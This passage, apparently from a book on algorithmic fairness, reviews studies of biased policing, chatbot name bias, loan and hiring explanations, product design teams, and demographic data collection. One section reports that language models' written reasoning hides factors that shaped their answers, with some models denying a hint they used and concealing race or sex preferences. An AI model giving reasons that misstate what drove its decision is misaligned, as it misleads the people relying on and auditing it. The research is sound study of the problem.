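The usual method compares people who are alike in everything the officers wrote down, which shrinks the gap to 3 or 4 points. But one reason officers could record was "furtive movements", which was correlated with race and a poor predictor of weapons. Adjusting for it treats a bad reason for a frisk as a good one. This is the same mistake as testing whether Duke Power's diploma rule excluded Black workers by comparing only people who had diplomas.

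Jung and colleagues adjusted for the facts officers recorded only to the extent that those facts predicted a weapon. They used about a million police stops of pedestrians from 2008 and 2009 to estimate how likely each person was to be armed, given everything on the officer's form. They then applied these estimates to 1.2 million later stops and found that officers frisked Black and Hispanic pedestrians about 15 percentage points more often than white pedestrians with the same estimated risk.

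The adjusted gap is larger than the raw one because the white people officers stopped were, on average, more likely to be carrying a weapon but less likely to be frisked. If officers had decided whom to frisk based on that risk alone, they would have frisked white people at a higher rate. The calculation does not show what the officers intended.

The risk estimates may be wrong, because officers see things that they don't write down and nobody knows whether the people they didn't frisk were armed. Jung and colleagues therefore calculated how large the errors would have to be to change the result. Officers found weapons in 1.7 percent of frisks, and large gaps would remain even if the estimated risks were off by half that figure, or 0.85 percentage points, on average. To judge whether errors of this size were likely, the researchers deleted 20 items describing the circumstances of each stop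 and estimated the risks again. The estimates changed by an average of 0.7 percentage points. This is reassuring, but it can't rule out that officers relied on something far more informative than anything on the form.

The method also depends on choosing the right outcome. If an auditor of the hospital program had adjusted for expected cost, she would have compared Black and white patients with the same costs, found that they got the same scores, and declared the program fair. If she had adjusted for illness instead, she would have found the gap. She can't use statistics to determine which outcome the hospital ought to care about.

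For hiring, the outcome would be job performance, which the pymetrics records don't include. The gaps across the 82 positions are large enough to need an explanation, but the available data don't show how much of them an employer could justify.

### OpenAI's study of its users' names

A chatbot's records raise a further difficulty because they consist of private conversations. ChatGPT can store a user's name and take it into account in later chats. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether ChatGPT gives people different answers depending on the sex or race their names suggest.

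Researchers took 1.1 million first messages in English that subscribers had sent up to January 2024, removed personal details, and had six models answer them again with different user names. Another model, GPT-4o, then checked pairs of answers for harmful stereotypes, such as advising Mary to become a nurse and John to become a doctor. It was not told which name each answer belonged to.

The answers vary at random, so some pairs will fit a stereotype by accident. For example, a user might ask for project ideas for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If half of all answers are about teaching regardless of the user's name, the woman will get teaching and the man engineering in a quarter of pairs, and the reverse will happen in another quarter. Eloundou and colleagues subtract the second share from the first, which gives zero. If women got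 teaching 60 percent of the time and men 40 percent, the result would be 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20.

Over a random sample of chats, the net rate for sex was below 0.1 percent for every model. It was higher for open-ended requests, and for GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest of the six models, it exceeded 2 percent when users asked for a story. The researchers found no significant differences in answer quality by sex or race. A single user can't detect a difference this rare, because she sees only the answers given under her own name. The total number of affected answers may still be large, because ChatGPT already had hundreds of millions of users.

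The findings on race are less certain than those on sex. To check GPT-4o's judgements, the researchers asked people to rate a sample of answers to publicly available prompts. The correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and the human ratings was 0.86 for sex, 0.75 for comparisons between Asian and white names, 0.67 for Black and white names, and only 0.34 for Hispanic and white names. In the Hispanic and white comparisons, GPT-4o and the human raters agreed on the direction less than half the time. Low rates of racial stereotyping, as judged by GPT-4o, are therefore weak evidence that Hispanic users would see no problem.

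Changing only the name also leaves the rest of the message the same, so this method can't detect worse answers to people who write in a dialect, make mistakes in English or ask about different things. The study covered four racial groups and two sexes, used mostly American data on names, and did not examine religion.

Outsiders can only partly replicate the study. OpenAI published the instructions that pass a user's profile to the model so that others could repeat the test with public prompts, but it could not, for good reason, share the private messages. Outsiders also could not exactly reproduce Memory, the feature that stores names from earlier chats. GPT-4o-mini's rates of stereotyping were about twice as high when the name came from Memory as when it came from a profile, so an outside test with profiles could underestimate the stereotyping some users encounter.

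OpenAI now runs a smaller version of the test on new models. It uses over 600 prompts that had drawn especially biased answers from GPT-4o-mini, and GPT-4o still rates the answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports a score of 0.0101, compared with 0.0072 for GPT-5.3 Instant and 0.0093 for GPT-5.2 Instant, with no statistically meaningful difference between them. These scores are the raw results divided by ten, because OpenAI considers the prompts about ten times as difficult as ordinary traffic, an estimate that only OpenAI can check. The test could also miss new stereotypes, since its prompts target the weaknesses of a model from 2024.

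OpenAI repeated the test for GPT-5.6. In both cases it compared only male and female names and published nothing on race, where the automated ratings had been least reliable. Other researchers could test for racial differences with public prompts and invented profiles, but only OpenAI could do so with its users' own requests.

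## Experiments on whether explanations reveal unequal treatment

Few people will see a company's records, but someone who is refused a loan may get an explanation of the decision. If the explanation showed that their sex or race had counted against them, they could complain without knowing how other applicants were treated. Researchers have tested whether explanations reveal such treatment, usually by showing people the decisions of a program that treats groups unequally.

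### One loan decision, factor by factor

An explanation method is a technique that states which inputs or reasons led to a system's output. One common kind gives a weight for each input. Suppose a program predicts whether a borrower will repay a small loan on time by adding up points (the numbers are invented):

| Factor | Applicant's entry | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | $4,800 | +0.3 |
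| Employment | Full-time | +0.4 |
| Occupation | Teacher's aide | −0.1 |
| State | Nevada | −0.1 |
| University | Bryn Mawr College | −0.7 |
| Total | | −0.2 |

The program uses logistic regression, a standard formula for yes-or-no predictions, in which a total of zero here means a 50 percent chance of repaying on time. A total of −0.2 means a 45 percent chance, so the program predicts that the borrower will pay late. Without the points for her university, the total would be +0.5 and the chance 62 percent, so the program would predict that she will repay on time. Her university, Bryn Mawr, is a women's college, but the table doesn't show this.

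The explanation is exact for a formula this simple, but for a model with millions of weights, the explanation method has to construct such a list. LIME, a popular method, makes many slightly altered copies of the application, records the model's prediction for each, and fits a simple formula that approximates the model's predictions for similar applications. Other methods report which change would have reversed the decision, or how similar applicants fared.

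### Noticing unfairness and correcting it

In *Explaining Models* (2019), Dodge, Liao and colleagues asked 160 American online workers to judge the fairness of predictions about whether defendants would reoffend. The predictions came from models that used data about defendants whom COMPAS had scored, and race was one of the inputs. Some workers saw predictions from a model trained on the raw data, and this model treated being Black as a sign of higher risk. Others saw predictions from a model trained on data that the researchers had adjusted to reduce this bias. Each worker got one of four styles of explanation for six cases and rated each prediction from 1 to 7.

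The most effective style of explanation stated what would have changed the prediction, for example that a Black defendant's prediction would have been different if he had been white. But it lowered ratings of the biased model only among workers who already thought it unfair to use race. About a third of workers considered race a fair factor or were neutral, and they rated the biased model no lower than the adjusted one. This result is somewhat tentative because the style's advantage became statistically significant only after the researchers accounted for workers' views on using race.

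In ordinary use, this style of explanation would seldom mention race. The biased model's weight for race was 0.177, enough to raise a Black defendant's estimated risk from 50 to about 54 percent. It affected every Black defendant's score, but changing race reversed the prediction in only 23 of roughly 1,000 test cases, all of them close to the cut-off. Dodge and colleagues made sure that two of each worker's six cases were of this kind, whereas a judge who read the explanations as cases came in would see race mentioned in about one of every 45.

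Someone who thinks a system is unfair still has to work out which of its decisions to overrule. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) had 600 people read 14 short biographies and decide whether each described a professor or a teacher. Everyone saw the same AI recommendations and earned a small bonus for each correct answer. The AI made six errors, all in line with gender stereotypes. It labelled three women who were professors as teachers, and three men who were teachers as professors.

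One group got no explanation, a second saw highlighted words relevant to the job, such as "research", and a third saw highlighted words that help predict a person's sex, such as "husband". The two sets of highlights came from different models, but the researchers chose biographies on which both models agreed, so the recommendations were identical. People who saw the gendered words still rated the AI as less fair, at an average of 2.5 out of 5, compared with 3.5 for those who saw the job-related words.

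In Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?*, people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when they saw the gendered words, but they didn't get better at telling its mistakes from its correct answers. Their accuracy was 58 percent with gendered words, 57 percent with job-related words and 59 percent with no explanation, and the differences could easily be due to chance. They would have scored 57 percent by following every recommendation.

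The explanations changed who was harmed by the errors. Without an explanation, people mistook 41 percent of women professors and 22 percent of men professors for teachers. Gendered highlights cut that gap from 19 points to about 10, because people labelled more women as professors and more men as teachers, regardless of their actual jobs. Job-related highlights looked reasonable but widened the gap, because they led people to follow the AI's stereotyped mistakes more closely. Schoeffer and colleagues also warn that a company could produce explanations that make a system look fairer than it is.

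### A protected attribute on display and a proxy that nobody recognises

The loan table above is based on an experiment by Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*. They took real loans from the lending website Prosper and randomly assigned each borrower a sex, with the odds set to make women appear to repay late more often. Some of their models used the borrower's sex, while others instead used the borrower's university, and some of the universities were women's colleges.

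Each of the 350 American online workers in the study judged five male and five female applicants. The AI predicted that three of the men and two of the women would repay on time, an impact ratio of 0.67 for women. Some participants saw only these predictions, while others also saw a chart of weighted factors. The table shows the chart's effect. An applicant counts as accepted if the participant expected on-time repayment or was neutral about a prediction of it.

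| Effect of adding an explanation | Applicant's sex displayed | University displayed |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the AI's fairness (five-point scale) | −0.89 | No significant change |
| Share of women accepted | −13 points | −7 points |
| Impact ratio for women | −0.13 | −0.10 |

People who saw a chart accepted fewer women than people who had no chart did, whether the chart displayed sex or the university. They noticed the unfairness only when it displayed sex. Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations may help people rationalise an unfair prediction instead of challenging it.

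Participants' comments support this. One wrote of an applicant from a women's college, "The applicant didn't go to a good college." The researchers had chosen liberal arts colleges with similar rankings, so this judgement probably came from the negative weight on the chart. Explanations also made people slightly more accurate, probably because the researchers had built the difference between men and women into the repayment data, so following the bias often gave the right answer. A lender that tested explanations only for accuracy would have considered them a success.

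The researchers then told everyone that the AI had favoured men, and told some of them which colleges were associated with women. Participants judged ten more applicants. Among those who had charts showing the college, the impact ratio rose by 0.10 after the first disclosure alone and by 0.16 after both. Without charts, the same disclosures did not significantly improve the ratio, even though people who got both rated the AI as less fair. The charts were useful once people knew that a college could indicate an applicant's sex, because they could see how heavily the college counted in each case.

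Much of this gain only reversed the harm the charts had done. People who saw a chart and both disclosures had an impact ratio just 0.03 higher than people who saw neither, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some participants were unmoved by the disclosures, including one who wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

All three experiments used online workers who were judging other people's cases. Loan officers might do better. A refused applicant has more reason to look closely, but she usually sees only her own explanation. She may know that Bryn Mawr is a women's college, but she can't tell whether the program penalises all such colleges or just hers. Most proxies are also harder to recognise, such as a postcode when the reader doesn't know who lives there.

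### Explanations that are less accurate for some groups

The models in these experiments were simple enough for the explanations to be reliable. As Rudin warns, a simple formula that explains a complicated model can't match it everywhere. One measure of the explanation's fidelity is the share of cases in which the formula and the model make the same prediction.

In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested whether fidelity is the same for every group. They applied four explanation methods to two kinds of complicated model that predicted income, success in the American bar exam, death in intensive care and reoffending. They compared racial groups for the bar exam and reoffending, and men and women for the other two. Fidelity differed by up to 7 percent between groups, and for disadvantaged groups it was as much as 21 percent below the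 overall average.

A pooled figure hides this too. Suppose the explanation agrees with the model for 95 percent of 900 white applicants and 75 percent of 100 Black applicants. Its overall fidelity is 93 percent, even though it mispredicts the model's decision for one Black applicant in four. When it gets a decision wrong, it can hardly be trusted to give the right reasons for that decision. If a bank used such explanations in its letters, the system would be more opaque to Black applicants than to white ones, and neither group could tell this from the letters.

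Unequal fidelity can also mislead an auditor about the system's fairness. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the gap between two groups' approval rates in the explanation differs from the real gap by exactly the difference between the explanation's average errors for the two groups. Suppose a model approves 60 percent of men and 40 percent of women. If the explanation shows the correct rate for men but 55 percent for women, the gap appears to be 5 points instead of 20. An auditor with access to the actual decisions should calculate the gap from those.

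When the researchers fitted the explanations, they gave more weight to poorly explained groups, which narrowed the differences in fidelity but didn't eliminate them. They found in a simulation that larger differences could make users' decisions less accurate for some groups, though a simulation can't show how often this happens in practice. Even equal fidelity might not be enough, since an accurate letter is of little use to a borrower who can't read its language. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argue that groups should also be equally able to understand explanations and act on them.

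### When a language model writes its own reasons

A language model can write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. This reasoning can leave out something that affected the answer, even though it may look like the most direct explanation possible. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes an early demonstration by Turpin and colleagues in 2023. They added text to questions to hint at a particular answer. The models' answers shifted towards the hint, but their reasoning didn't mention it. Later researchers found the same problem in models built for reasoning, some of which wrote that they saw no hint while using it.

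Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether race and sex could influence models' hiring decisions. They gave models real CVs under different names and told them not to discriminate. With simple instructions, the models treated the groups almost equally. But when the researchers added a description of Meta from its careers page, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, answering only yes or no, all favoured Black candidates over white ones by 6 to 9 percentage points.

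Asking for reasons first removed this gap, so written reasoning can reduce bias. But the gap returned when the instructions also limited acceptance to the top 10 percent of candidates. Across all the tests, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, and any bias favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

Reading the stated reasons would not have revealed this unequal treatment. Karvonen and Marks searched them for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, and neither check found any mention of race or sex. They also looked at 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex, and the reasoning never mentioned either.

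Hidden preferences in AI models can work against minority candidates. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, made 4,000 versions of 100 anonymised CVs for Singapore, changing details such as languages, hobbies and volunteering. The 18 models they tested favoured details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. The models could infer ethnicity from languages alone. Asking them for an explanation didn't reliably reduce the bias and may have increased it.

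*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for such hidden influences. One language model lists attributes that might matter and writes paired versions of each application, with and without each attribute. The method then looks for attributes that shift a second model's decisions in one direction more often than expected by chance. It reports an attribute as hidden if the second model cites it as a reason in no more than 30 percent of the decisions that changed.

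Researchers tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. In hiring, five models had a hidden preference for women and five had a hidden preference for candidates with Black-sounding names or affiliations, mostly of about 3 to 5 points. In the loan test, Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate was 3.7 points higher for applicants from minority religions than for others, but it cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the decisions that changed with the applicant's religion. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it described the applicant's debts as decisive in one case and as outweighed by good credit in the other, though each explanation would have seemed reasonable on its own.

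Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related attribute in 67.5 percent of its answers, compared with 6 percent for GPT-4.1. This openness didn't make it unbiased, and it sometimes mentioned an applicant's background only to dismiss it as irrelevant. But someone reading its reasoning would at least know to check whether race had affected the decision.

These results are somewhat uncertain because a rewritten application may differ in more than the intended attribute. When Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to follow a secret bias, their method detected it 85 percent of the time, so it probably misses some real biases. All seven models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

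Training might make stated reasons more reliable. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 models on tasks such as mathematics and judging the sentiment of a text. In general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4, fewer than 18 percent of the written steps were necessary for the answer. In OpenAI's o4-mini, which was trained specifically to reason, 74 to 88 percent were necessary on five of six tasks.

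That is encouraging for mathematics, but a decision can depend on every written step and also on the applicant's race. In the loan test, Arcuschin and colleagues found the same number of hidden biases in a model trained for reasoning as in a related model without that training. Karvonen and Marks suggest that the task matters too. A model may need its written steps to solve a hard problem, but it can easily produce a plausible reason for rejecting a CV.

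### What developers can do with explanations

Defenders of explanation methods can reply that these methods still help developers, who can examine thousands of cases and change the system. The experiments partly support this. Goyal and colleagues calculated each input's correlation with sex to check which inputs could serve as proxies. The correlation was at least 0.27 for the women's colleges and at most 0.014 for the other numerical inputs. The proxy that participants missed was obvious in the data, but only because the researchers knew each borrower's sex. Dodge and colleagues could likewise see that adjusting the data had worked, because the model's weight for race moved close to zero, from 0.177 to −0.036.

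The best evidence comes from Karvonen and Marks, who examined the models' internal processing instead of relying on the reasons the models gave. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers averaged these numbers over texts about Black people and over texts about white people, and used the difference between the averages as a direction representing race. They did the same for sex. While the model processed a CV, they moved its internal numbers along each direction to the midpoint between the two groups. For example, if white candidates averaged +2 on the race direction and Black candidates −2, every candidate would be set to 0.

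This reduced the bias to below 2.5 percentage points in all the open models tested, and usually to below 1 point, in settings where instructions not to discriminate had failed. It also reduced bias when CVs contained no names but mentioned a historically Black college such as Howard or Morehouse, so it worked on at least one proxy for race. However, it lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by between 0.1 and 1.1 points for three of the models and by 3.7 points for the fourth.

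However, Karvonen and Marks first found the bias by changing names and comparing decisions, as an outside tester would, and they confirmed the repair the same way. Looking inside the models helped them fix a problem they already knew about. The repair also requires access to a model's internal numbers, which an employer that rents a commercial model doesn't have. It covered only differences between Black and white candidates and between men and women, so a developer who wanted to protect Muslim or Dalit applicants would have to separately identify the directions for religion and caste in those numbers and test whether the repair worked for those applicants.

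## Research on design teams and the users they imagine

Karvonen and Marks could repair only the biases they had thought to look for. A product team may overlook a group of users long before anyone trains a model. The evidence on this comes from case histories and interviews with people who build products. It is good at showing how teams come to overlook a group, but it rarely shows how many users suffer as a result.

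### Designing for everybody

In January 1994 a group of volunteers in Amsterdam opened De Digitale Stad (the Digital City), one of Europe's first online community networks. It offered free email, internet access and debates on local politics, through menus laid out like a town with a post office and a town hall. The founders wanted everyone to be able to join, so they installed public terminals, including one in an old people's home. A survey that April found that only 9 percent of users were women.

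In a 2004 paper summarised in AcaWiki's *Configuring the User as Everybody*, Nelly Oudshoorn, Els Rommes and Marcelle Stienstra compared the Digital City with New Topia, a commercial service that ran on a television and a phone line. Both design teams consisted mainly of men, aimed their service at everybody and did little or no testing before launch. Both services appealed mostly to young men. Other people found them frustrating or dull and stayed away.

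In *Gender in the Design of the Digital City of Amsterdam*, Rommes, van Oost and Oudshoorn used interviews and documents to reconstruct how the system was designed. When they asked the main programmer what users had wanted, he laughed. The team had built the system because it thought the internet was important. The programmer had enjoyed discovering the internet by trial and error, and he wanted newcomers to do the same. The team started from simple menu software but added about six other packages because the founders didn't want to offer a cut-down internet, and the same key then did different things in different parts of the city. The manual's writer learned the system himself and wrote down what he had learned. He assured readers that the basics were easy for anyone who had worked with a computer before, a group that in the Netherlands at that time included more men than women.

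Rommes (2000) uses the term "I-methodology" for this habit of designers seeing themselves as representative of the users. It is often unconscious and requires no ill will. It doesn't require opacity either, since anyone who logged in could see how the menus worked. *Gendered User-Representations* reports that the designers had seen the survey. They knew about the shortage of women but didn't consider it urgent.

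It's impossible to tell from the 9 percent figure how much of the gap the design caused, because more men than women owned computers. If women had made up 10 percent of the Dutch people with a modem, the menus would have put off hardly any of the women who could log in. The public terminals offer a partial check, because nobody needed a modem to use them. Nobody counted their users, but designers recalled that the typical one was a man of about twenty, which suggests that ownership wasn't the whole explanation.

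### An airport scanner with two buttons

In *#TravelingWhileTrans, Design Justice, and Escape from the Matrix of Domination*, Costanza-Chock (2020) describes going through security at Detroit's airport in 2017 as a nonbinary trans person. Before each scan, an officer has to press a blue button for male or a pink one for female. The scanner then compares the traveller's body with a statistical norm for that sex. Costanza-Chock's groin area sets off the alarm if the officer presses "female", and the chest does if the officer presses "male". Either way, a body search follows, and the rules call for an officer of the traveller's own gender, which again leaves two options.

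A better detection algorithm wouldn't solve this as long as the officer has to choose between two norms that don't fit. The buttons, the body data and the search rule all assume that everyone is plainly male or female, so changing one would leave the others in place. According to an article listed on Pacific Standard's *trans rights* page, the creator of the scanning technology considers the buttons unnecessary and ineffective.

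Costanza-Chock adds that most trans people know how the scanner works, because it affects them directly, while most other people have no idea. The manufacturer could therefore have learned about the problem by asking the people whom the scanner served badly.

The essay uses the scanner to introduce design justice, an approach that grew out of a 2015 workshop in Detroit. It argues that design shapes nearly everyone's life but few people take part in it, and that the people it harms most tend to have the least say. Good intentions don't correct this, because designers reproduce assumptions they haven't noticed. The Design Justice Network therefore asks designers to put the people who will live with a design at the center of the process, to judge the design by its effect on them rather than by what the designer intended, and to act more as facilitators than as experts.

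The two-button design makes it clear that false alarms will recur, but one traveller's account can't show how often they happen to trans people, or to the Black women, Sikh men, Muslim women and disabled people whom the essay also mentions. The argument's premises are hard to dispute. Its conclusion is more open to question, because the people affected may disagree with one another, and someone who knows that a scanner fails her may not know how to build a better one. Other passengers also have a stake in what the scanner misses, so somebody still has to weigh false alarms against missed weapons.

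### Seven decisions behind one essay scorer

Suppose a company builds a program to mark school essays. At every stage, someone makes a decision that seems sensible but makes it easier to overlook students who learned English as a second language.

| Stage | Decision | Consequence for second-language writers |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Save teachers marking time, since schools will pay for that | Nobody asks whether these students need advice more than marks |
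| Categories | Record each student's sex and ethnicity | No column shows who they are |
| Data | Buy 20,000 essays that teachers have already marked | The collection contains few of their best essays |
| Target | Predict the teacher's mark | A teacher's dislike of their phrasing counts as correct |
| Tests | Report one pooled figure for agreement with teachers | Errors on their essays barely change it |
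| Release | Sell to every school district at once | Districts where they are the majority get a program tested mostly on others |
| Complaints | Correct each disputed mark separately | Nobody notices that the disputes come from one group |

The data stage does more damage than the total of 20,000 essays suggests. If second-language writers wrote 5 percent of the essays, and teachers gave top marks to 3 percent of theirs and 15 percent of the rest, the program gets 30 examples of a top essay by a second-language writer and 2,850 by anyone else. It will probably learn that top essays read as if a native speaker had written them.

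Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, interviewed an engineer on an essay-scoring product who needed examples of high-scoring essays by African American students, but these were very rare in the data. A technical director in the same study thought that teams focus too quickly on ethnicity and gender, and that for a writing tool, whether the writer is a native speaker might be more relevant.

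The choice of target is harder to fix, because even testing by group may not reveal the harm. If teachers marked second-language writers too low, a program that copies those marks will show no error for these writers when tested against them, just as the hospital program in Obermeyer's study correctly predicted costs for Black patients. The company would have to pay people to mark the writing again, after they had agreed on how to treat unfamiliar phrasing.

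Opacity matters most at the complaints stage, where each student sees only her own mark. Publishing the code would not undo the earlier decisions, but it might let outsiders object to the target sooner.

### What practitioners report about their own teams

Holstein and colleagues interviewed 35 people from 25 product teams at ten large companies, then surveyed 267 practitioners. Only 21 percent of survey respondents said their team prioritized fairness a lot or more, and 36 percent answered "not at all". About half of the respondents who were asked whether their team had found possible fairness problems said it had. Of the rest, 80 percent suspected their products had problems nobody had found yet.

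Many teams learn about such problems from the public. About half of respondents said it was very or extremely accurate that their team often discovered serious problems only after release, despite running user studies. One engineer said that teams find out when "someone raises hell online". User studies miss these problems partly because they are small. A researcher who worked on chatbots could recruit only 8 or 10 people at a time. If a group makes up 5 percent of users, a random sample of ten will include none of its members about 60 percent of the time (0.95<sup>10</sup>).

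A complaint doesn't guarantee a repair either, because the team may not know enough to recognise the errors. Customers told one image-captioning team that its product kept misidentifying celebrities from certain countries. The obvious remedy was to add more photographs, but nobody on the team knew what the Taiwanese stars looked like, so they couldn't check that the new pictures showed the right person. A developer on the team said that they used a carefully built test set to discover that the product often labelled women doctors as nurses.

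These figures probably make the industry look better than it was. Holstein and colleagues recruited through personal contacts and sought out teams whose products had already attracted bad press, so their interviewees may have cared more than usual about fairness.

In interviews, people report what they remember and are willing to admit. Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, watched teams plan tests of how an AI system performs for different groups. They worked with 33 practitioners from ten teams at three companies, and seven of the teams completed the workshops. Barocas, Krones and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, had pointed out that such tests are simple in concept but involve many choices, some of which affect the results. The workshops give a good idea of how teams make those choices.

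One team was building a fraud detector for companies that run money-transfer platforms. The fraud specialists wanted it to be as strict as possible, while the business side didn't want it to flag nearly every client. The team brought the two sides together and in the end let the platform companies decide how to measure performance, but nobody consulted the people whose payments the detector might wrongly flag.

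Few teams had regular contact with such people, so they relied on their own experience. Several considered testing their products on data from their own colleagues. One participant objected that this would cover only people who "type like us, talk like us". This would repeat the Digital City's mistake, but here it would affect the test as well as the product.

Teams also had to decide which groups to test first. Some participants proposed multiplying the severity of a problem by the share of users it affected, which disadvantages small groups in the same way as the unfairness measure of Kearns and colleagues. Others favoured groups they already had data on, problems that were easy to fix, or failures that could embarrass the company. All these rules tend to postpone work on small groups that the team knows little about.

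Madaio and colleagues encouraged the teams to continue planning between the two workshops, which were two to six weeks apart, but none of the teams discussed it during that time. Participants described pressure to release products in many languages and countries at once, so lack of time is a more likely explanation than indifference.

More recent interviews produced similar findings. Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, interviewed 26 practitioners whose work spanned 23 countries and found that fairness often ranked below model performance, deadlines and missing features. They also note that written requirements can be vague. In one example, a loan system must treat applicants fairly "regardless of their financial background". A lender has to consider applicants' finances, so a developer could hardly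 tell whether the system met this requirement.

*Searching for Structure*, an article on gender in the design of technology, maintains that men still develop most technical products, and develop them for men. A recent sample fits the first half of that claim. For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), researchers interviewed 19 people who evaluate products built on language models. Five were women, which the researchers consider typical of the industry. The makeup of the sample can't show whether the products are also made for men, because that depends on how well they work for women.

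The samples from 2018 and 2025 differ too much to show whether practice has improved, but they suggest that the obstacles Holstein and colleagues described remain.

### Why American categories miss caste and religion

A team may carefully test how its system works for each group of users but take its list of groups from the wrong country. For *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*, Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021) interviewed 36 researchers, activists and lawyers who work with marginalised Indian communities. They argue that research on fairness in AI takes its categories, laws and measuring scales from the West, especially the United States. By their count, only one of the 138 papers at a leading conference in 2019 and 2020 engaged substantially with a non-Western setting.

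A test by race and sex does not cover caste or religion, although Dalits make up about 17 percent of India's population and Muslims 14 percent. Adding these categories is only a start, because the usual proxies also work differently in India. In the United States, a postcode is often a strong indicator of race because of past segregation. Indian postcodes are less informative because many contain slums next to expensive houses. A surname, a traditional occupation or spending on beef may be more informative. Skin tone corresponds only loosely to Indian social groups, and the Fitzpatrick scale that Buolamwini and Gebru used is not calibrated on India's range of skin tones. The meaning of a proxy can also vary within India. One interviewee remarked that a motorbike marks its owner as rich in a village but is a nuisance in Mumbai.

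American methods also tend to assume that each record describes one person. In India women often borrow phones, and men answer household surveys on women's behalf. One interviewee found that women took out loans in male relatives' names because they expected credit scoring to treat them unfairly. When such a woman repays, her relative's record improves. A lender that then compares its program's results for men and women will count her repayment as a man's and may conclude that women have little credit history.

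The interviewees described India's AI engineers as mostly men from privileged castes and classes. A legal researcher added that Brahmins in Silicon Valley don't question the social order they grew up in, and that their white colleagues don't understand caste well enough to notice the harm. An American company could therefore hire many Indian engineers, look diverse by its own categories, and still have nobody who would think to test for caste bias.

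Attempts to adapt foreign products can go wrong in a similar way. A face recognition service that police used in eight Indian states retrained a Western model on photographs of film stars. As Sambasivan and colleagues observe, these stars are overwhelmingly fair-skinned, so the new photographs probably did little to improve recognition of darker-skinned Indians.

India also has its own standard of fairness. Nearly all the interviewees mentioned reservations, the constitutional quotas for disadvantaged groups in areas such as public employment. A hiring program could satisfy the four-fifths rule and still miss a quota if few members of the group had applied.

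The study relies on experts to speak for communities and doesn't measure how often any product fails. Later tests of language models found that caste had little effect on scores for whole CVs but a large effect on marriage ratings, so the interviews are more useful for deciding where developers should look than for predicting what they will find.

### The dilemma over recording protected attributes

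A team that thinks of the right group may still be unable to test for it, because nobody recorded who belongs to it. For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2020), Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues interviewed 38 practitioners from 26 organisations, most of them American technology companies. Virtually every company that collected its own data knew its users' sex and age. Outside hiring, health care and parts of finance, few practitioners had data on race, so most did not try to test for racial bias. One said that colleagues ask "Where's race?" every time the team presents an assessment.

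Privacy law, fear of bad publicity, and lawyers' worries about what a test might find all discourage companies from testing how well their products work for a minority group. If a company discovers a gap and has no plan to close it, it has produced evidence that somebody could use against it in court. Not knowing is then safer for the company, though clearly not for the group. This is an unusual kind of opacity, since the company avoids learning something about its own product.

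At some lenders, a compliance team estimates borrowers' race, tests each finished model and sends it back if it discriminates, while the engineers never see the race data. This makes it harder for engineers to design around the test, but it also leaves them knowing little about whom their models harm.

In *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) set out the case for recording demographic data and the risks of doing so. Without such data, companies tend to release a system and patch it when individuals report discrimination, while less conspicuous harm stays hidden. During the covid-19 pandemic, for example, many state and local authorities in the United States left patients' race out of health records, which obscured how vulnerable Black, Indigenous and Latino communities were until the records improved. Statistical methods can only partly make up for such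 gaps, as the mathematics of unrecorded attributes shows.

Collecting demographic data can put people at risk. Someone with access to a list of people's religion, sexuality or immigration status can use it to discriminate against them or, in the case of immigration status, to deport them. If a lending app asked its Indian customers for their caste, a prejudiced lender could use the answers to discriminate against them. Andrus and Villeneuve also worry that the company collecting the data gets to decide what the groups are and what counts as treating them unfairly.

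Teams can also misclassify users. At one social media company, users could choose "custom gender", but a practitioner there warned that this didn't mean nonbinary, and that "unknown" covered both people who had refused to answer and those who had never filled in the field. Guessing users' demographics is usually worse. One hiring team built a tool that estimated applicants' sex and ethnicity from their names and internet addresses, then dropped it, partly because it was buggy.

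Asking people directly gives the most accurate labels but often the fewest. Suppose a product has 10,000 users, including 500 from a minority. If 10 percent answer a voluntary question about ethnicity, the company can identify 50 minority users, well short of the roughly 280 required in the earlier example. The number will be even lower if minority users trust the company less. When one platform asked its users whether they would share more about themselves, they asked what it would stop showing them as a result.

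The two sides disagree most directly over keeping permanent records on every user. A company that tests a speech recogniser on paid recruits doesn't need such records and can delete the recordings afterwards, but a bank has to know which groups its real applicants belong to. An independent body could hold this information and return only totals for each group, or encryption could restrict its use to audits. Practitioners told Holstein and colleagues that the technology would solve only part of the problem, since they would still have to convince people that it was secure. Totals can also expose individuals. If a branch had only one Sikh applicant and reports that it refused all its Sikh applicants, everyone who knows him learns that he was refused.

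On balance, collecting the data is easiest to defend when the company has already planned the test and someone has the authority to act on the result. If neither is true, members of the group risk exposure and probably get nothing in return.

### Diverse teams and participatory design

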